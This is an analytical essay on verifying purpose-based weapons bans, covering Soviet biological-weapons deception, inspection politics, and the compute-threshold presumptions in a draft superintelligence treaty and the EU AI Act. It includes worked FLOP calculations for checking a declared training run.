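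Inspectors looking for cheating also see things that would help their own government in a war. If a state reveals too much, its rival gains more by using that information to attack or outbuild it than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

They argue that this happened in Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it. The fear was reasonable, since the United States reportedly did use the inspectors' commission to spy. To outsiders the obstruction looked like an attempt to hide weapons. But Iraq had an innocent reason for it, as a laboratory might for locking its doors, so the obstruction was weaker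 evidence than it seemed.

Coe and Vaynman's calculation is too favourable to arms control in one respect, because it assumes that monitors can miss a cheat but never accuse an honest state. They note that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change the results much, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because a state that complied might be punished anyway. This is a serious problem for a purpose-based ban with nineteen false alarms for every three cheats caught.

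Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that a technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement. The paper considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor any AI training run above a certain size. Software that could spot an undeclared run from chip records, electricity use and satellite pictures might also reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The inspected state would worry about what future software might extract from the same data, so it would supply less. The gaps would give the agreement's opponents in the other country a reason to demand stricter inspections, which would increase the fear of spying.

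He also argues that governments decide politically how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from science. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley calls his remedy filterability. A monitoring system should report whether a state has complied, reveal as little else as possible, and let that state check what the system has collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

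In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman recount that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded partly because American negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

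A sensor can tell a banned missile from a permitted one because the two differ physically. A filter for purpose is much harder to build, because a person or program has to read the instructions an army has given its AI model.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to make agents in wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order.

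Much of this was hidden inside Biopreparat, the pharmaceutical complex that made vaccines. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the defence ministry's own biological facilities had about 15,000 more. Civilian work never took up much more than 15 per cent of activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites, but that was enough to give visitors something genuine to see.

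The institutes also misled their own staff. A presentation published by the University of Maryland (2019) describes two cover stories. The first, for local people, was that an institute did civilian research. Behind it was a second, that the secret work was for defence against germ weapons. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know the work was offensive. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have failed to guess. Even so, an inspector who interviewed Vector's staff might have met hundreds of people who sincerely said they were defending their country.

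According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, Western intelligence missed the Soviet production of weapons material entirely until news leaked of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The National Security Archive reports that American analysts reexamined satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound.

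US agencies disagreed about what the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk implied about the Soviet military compound there. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a formerly secret document, records that the other agencies on an intelligence committee saw a high probability that the compound still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. The source of the outbreak was settled scientifically only when *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

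In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. By then the Soviet Union had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years.

Some Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States, which had closed its weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a visit by four Soviet officials in August 1972 to former weapons laboratories that were being converted for cancer research. The health minister, who led the group, complained that the visit was superficial, and KGB officers went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still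 doing the same work. Seeing empty laboratories couldn't convince anyone who suspected that the programme had moved to universities and private companies.

American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. After President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the programme was secretly continuing. They stopped in mid-1971, once other parts of the government found out. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception didn't influence the Soviet decision to cheat.

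The biological treaty has no inspectors, so the Soviet case is not a fair test of purpose-based bans that do. A British and American team did visit Biopreparat in January 1991, but the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had already told their governments what went on there, and the Soviet hosts still lied about what the visitors were seeing.

### What a ban is worth when nobody can verify it

Pasechnik's defection also supports an objection to the whole argument. Large secret programmes need orders, budgets and staff, so insiders can reveal them even when intentions cannot be observed. An insider's report can be far stronger evidence than a locked door. Suppose insiders expose 40 per cent of illicit laboratories and invent stories about one honest laboratory in 500. An illicit laboratory is then 200 times likelier to be reported than an honest one, which is more than the 171 times needed for 90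 per cent confidence.

Documents can be just as revealing. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while he was denying it to the American president and the British prime minister.

Nobody can arrange for an insider to defect when evidence is needed. Researchers obtained the Soviet papers only in 2006. Coe and Vaynman attribute the exposure of much of Iraq's hidden weapons work to a family quarrel that led Saddam Hussein's son-in-law to defect in 1995. Informants also lie, as an Iraqi codenamed Curveball did before the invasion of Iraq, when American officials believed his invented story about mobile germ laboratories. A programme with a handful of engineers and a fine-tuned AI model also has far fewer potential defectors than one with 50,000 employees.

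A second defence of the ban is that it makes cheating harder and less rewarding even when nobody is watching. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet authorities classified the biological programme more highly than even the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Each institute had two KGB departments to guard its secrets. The government also couldn't openly threaten anyone with weapons it claimed not to have, which is the opposite of what Coe and Vaynman assume about a successful cheat. Secrecy therefore made the weapons less useful as well as harder to detect.

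The Soviet leadership also seems to have worried about how its own people would react. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, announced that the treaty had taken effect but didn't print the articles containing the ban, and Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about it. The leadership would have had little reason to hide the ban if it had meant nothing to them.

These disadvantages didn't stop the Soviet Union. The University of Maryland presentation suggests that the end of the American programme may even have motivated it, by giving its military a chance to gain an advantage. A ban that only honest governments obey can make cheating more attractive. The ban may still have discouraged less determined governments, but nobody can count the programmes it prevented.

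The third and most convincing defence is that a clear rule makes it easier to act when evidence appears. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could say that the Soviet Union had promised not to make germ weapons, so they didn't have to argue about whether a country was entitled to them. In 1992 American pressure led the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to admit publicly that the programme had existed, and that September Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities. American and European money for converting the civilian and agricultural institutes also gave outsiders access to them and assurance that their work was now legitimate.

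But enforcement was slow and incomplete. British and American leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 but did not get it closed. Russian negotiators then stalled the talks on military sites until those talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg submitted his account to Congress in 2014.

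The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Britain and the United States did at first want to settle the Soviet matter quietly, though they also feared weakening Gorbachev when his government was close to collapse. A treaty can give other governments a legal case for enforcement, but they still have to be willing to use it.

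Enforcement after the fact also depends on having time to discover the violation. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for years without starting a biological war, so the delay in exposing its program was dangerous but not disastrous. A government that secretly developed a hostile AI system might use it, or lose control of it, before a defector revealed the project.

The prospect of inspection had some effect on the Soviet leadership. In November 1986, while diplomats were negotiating the chemical treaty, the Politburo began discussing what foreign inspectors might find. It planned to destroy the germ stockpiles and weapon-filling machines, which no inspector could have mistaken for vaccine work, but to continue the advanced research.

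## Adding measurable limits to a purpose test

Inspectors can count a company's chips and measure how long it runs them, but they can't see what it intends. A treaty that bans a purpose can therefore add a presumption that anyone who crosses a measurable limit has that purpose. Inspectors then only need to establish that somebody crossed the limit.

Criminal courts in some countries already presume a person's purpose from a measured quantity. In Singapore, a court presumes that a person caught with more than two grams of heroin meant to traffic it, and the person has to prove otherwise. The chemical treaty's schedules also use quantities, but only to decide which plants must report and admit inspectors, so exceeding a threshold creates no presumption about a company's purpose.

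The size of a training run is weak evidence of a bad purpose on its own. Suppose 5 of 100 AI companies secretly want to build a banned system, and 3 of those 5 carry out training runs above a size limit. If 38 of the 95 honest companies do so too, only 3 of the 41 companies above the limit, or 7 per cent, are cheating. Now suppose the treaty requires permission for runs above the limit. Nearly all the honest companies will apply for it or stay below the limit. If the same 3 companies exceed the limit without permission, along with one honest company that miscounts, 3 of those 4 are cheating. It is therefore much fairer to presume a bad purpose when a company carries out a large run without permission than to presume it from size alone.

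### Presuming the aim of superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a presumption of this kind. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted it because they think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to "seek to" do either. The definition covers any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, and whether somebody is seeking to build one depends on their intentions.

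Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the agreement's training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser can therefore rely on evidence of how much computing a developer used, without having to prove what the developer intended.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), lacked this link. It banned very large training runs in one paragraph and superintelligence in another, so a government that proved a rival had carried out an oversized run would have proved only a breach of the cap.

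The difference matters most for enforcement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the Scher text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, about the dangers of superintelligence, lets governments take "protective actions" against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. These can include sabotaging computers or bombing a data centre. Under the presumption, that aim can be inferred from a count of arithmetic operations, so the count could help to justify an air strike. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies governments should first try measures such as sanctions.

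The presumption has no exception for a developer that proves it had another aim. A company could dispute the figures or show that it had permission, but evidence that it only wanted a better translation program would not help.

### The limits and the exemptions

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Both versions of the draft set the same limits.

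| Training | FLOP used | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Either | Above 10²² but within those limits | Needs approval and may be monitored |
| Either | Below 10²² | Free |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could take them back. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop people making large improvements to those models.

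Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also limit hardware by requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross a limit by accident.

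The two versions differ on who decides and on how much research to restrict.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | 15 states, mostly deciding by majority |
| Approval of a monitored run | In writing, from American and Chinese inspectors on site | From an international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
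| Training methods | Only those on an approved list | No approved list |
| Exemptions | Granted by a technical body, subject to either country's veto | Granted by a two-thirds vote of the council |
| Restricted AI research | Work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine inspections | Any improvement in how developers make or run the most advanced models, and all AI research outside machine learning |

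The exemptions can cover safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the agency's head considers safe. They can allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. This brings purpose back into the rules, but a developer, such as the laboratory that hoped to cure cancer with superintelligence, has to apply first and somebody else decides.

Under the two-thirds rule, ten votes on the 15-member council would be enough for an exemption, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. In the version that gives them a veto, either country could stop a rival's medical model to protect its own companies. Both governments are more likely to join that version, but other countries have less reason to trust it.

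The research restrictions also require judgements about purpose or effect. Suppose a hospital's engineers find a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Scher and colleagues would not restrict medical research unless it advances general abilities, but this method might work just as well for a chatbot. Officials would have to decide whether it advances general abilities. The wording in If Anyone Builds It leaves less room for argument, but only because it restricts more. In both versions, officials can ban a restricted project or allow it under monitoring.

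### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Those capabilities put it in the class of models with systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

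This presumption depends on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's intent, so a provider can contest it with evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The provider may then argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks.

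The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the provider. The provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast test results, and the Commission also advises it to describe the model's size, data and training methods. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. In the meantime, the provider must still carry out its duties.

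A provider cannot take a model out of the class by adding safeguards. A model that could design a dangerous virus stays in the class even if filters block every request for one, although the filters count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. This is sensible, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria for rebuttal as "qualitative and discretionary". The standard also changes over time, since a model with abilities that were exceptional in 2025 may no longer be among the most advanced in 2027.

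The Commission does not appear to have announced any successful rebuttal. One could easily go unnoticed, because the Act requires a public list of the models with systemic risk but not of those that avoided that classification. The Commission has also only been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

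The Commission also recognises that some large models are narrow. A model that generates text and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would normally count as general-purpose, but not if all it can do well is transcribe speech. Under the superintelligence draft, a transcription model slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal without an exemption, and its developer would be presumed to want superintelligence. The EU's presumption can be looser because a mistake only means some tests and paperwork for the provider.

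### One training run through the checks

To see how inspectors would check a declaration, suppose a hospital group wants a model that summarises medical letters. The model will have 7 billion weights and learn from 2 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations for each weight and token:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

The run is above 10²² FLOP and below 10²⁴, so the group needs approval and may get it. The group declares the model's purpose, code and data, and a plan to use 64 H100s for about 15 days. The plan is plausible because if 16 chips take 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP, 64 chips take 15.3 days for 8.4 times as much (7.3 × 8.4 ÷ 4).

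In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site. They check that the code uses only approved methods. Because the letters are confidential, they look at the data under supervision. Any data unrelated to medical letters needs an explanation. If the inspectors are satisfied, they approve the run in writing, and can ask for copies of the model as it trains.

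During the run, inspectors can use cameras, electricity meters and measurements of network traffic to check that the chips are following the plan. They can also repeat some of the training. For example, the group could save the model's weights at 1,000 points and record a digital fingerprint of each copy so that nobody can alter it later. The inspectors would then choose some stretches at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results.

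If the group had secretly used other data in 50 of the 1,000 stretches, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The checks would take about 6 per cent as much computing as the original run. But chips sometimes round numbers differently, so the inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide a change among them.

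Now suppose the meters show that the chips worked at full speed for 25 days. The extra time is enough for another 5 × 10²² FLOP. Perhaps some chips failed and the engineers had to start again, in which case the logs and saved copies should show it. If the group has no explanation, it may have trained a second model without approval.

It is unclear whether the presumption would then apply. The presumption covers work that violates "the limits described in Article IV", which could mean only the prohibitions or also the need for approval above 10²². On the wider reading, the hospital group would be presumed to want superintelligence because of a model that took less than a fiftieth of the computing DeepSeek used for V3. The drafters should limit the presumption to runs above the prohibited levels and treat smaller breaches as failures to get approval.

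If everything matches, the inspectors have established that the hospital group did what it declared, but not why. An intelligence agency could have paid for the same run to summarise intercepted letters, and every check would have had the same result.

The methods for recovering traces of fine-tuning have the same limit. They could show that a declaration is false, but if it is true, they could not show the motive behind it.

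Checking how people use the finished model is harder still. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can detect new training much more easily than they can rule out dangerous work by an existing model. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so slow cables could prevent large-scale training but would not stop the hospital's model from reading intercepted letters.

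Checks on declared runs also cannot reveal a secret one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. By their figures, 1,000 chips could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 chips in about four months. The draft therefore relies on tracking chips from the factory, surprise inspections and whistleblowers as well. Military data centres could get less intrusive checks, which would make them an obvious place to hide a banned project.

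### Small models and better methods

Compute limits can miss dangerous models that are small. Gupta and Reddie criticise compute thresholds using the example of the models on Ukrainian drones, which would probably need no approval under the superintelligence draft. That is consistent with the draft's purpose, which is to prevent a much more capable kind of AI. But a treaty that also covered weapons would have to apply its purpose test below the threshold without a presumption, so inspectors would again have to examine labels, training objectives and connections to weapons. The EU partly addresses the problem of small models by letting the Commission add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP to the systemic-risk class on other grounds.

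Better training methods are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, and to the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Chips equivalent to today's 16 |
|---|---|---|
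| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

After a little over four years, anyone could train such a model without telling the inspectors. If governments lowered the hardware limit to keep the same protection, they would have to monitor individual chips within three years, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, one invention, the transformer design used in most language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

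Governments can respond by reviewing the limits, which Miotti proposed doing at least once a year. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. The council then has to approve the change. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the text as of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10²⁵. Each reduction in a limit would bring more harmless work under inspection.

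The other response is to slow the improvements, which is why the superintelligence draft restricts research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a compute limit alone, even one below what companies commonly use, would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The research restrictions are therefore essential to the draft, but they are also its most intrusive part and the hardest to verify, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without anything as hard to hide as a new chip factory.

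The draft also depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could speed up work on superintelligence by much. Models have become far more capable since then, and a limit on new training does not restrict the models people already have. Scher and colleagues warned that the longer governments waited, the more closely inspectors would have to watch how people used AI.

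### When a presumption replaces the purpose test

A presumption that nobody can rebut is in effect an object-based ban. The superintelligence draft still uses the word "aim", but the FLOP count decides the case, so a developer would lose even with perfect evidence of peaceful intentions.

This is a reasonable choice for superintelligence, because good intentions don't make a system easier to control. But banning the training would be more honest than accusing a careless company of seeking something that could destroy humanity. The accusation could also do harm if another government treated it as grounds for an attack.

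For hostile uses such as blacking out a city, intentions do matter, because a power company may need the same model to find weaknesses in its own network. The presumption should then be rebuttable. The specimen AI clause could have a fifth paragraph:

> 5. If a Party trains a hazardous AI system above the limit in the Annex without approval, the other Parties shall presume a prohibited purpose unless that Party produces records that support a permitted purpose.

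Keeping the number in an annex would let governments change it without amending the treaty. The paragraph requires only records of a particular run, so it does not require the kind of proof that Iraq could not give. It would work best against a government that kept no records or refused to share them. A government that planned its deception from the start would have a permitted purpose, matching data and well-kept logs to show inspectors.
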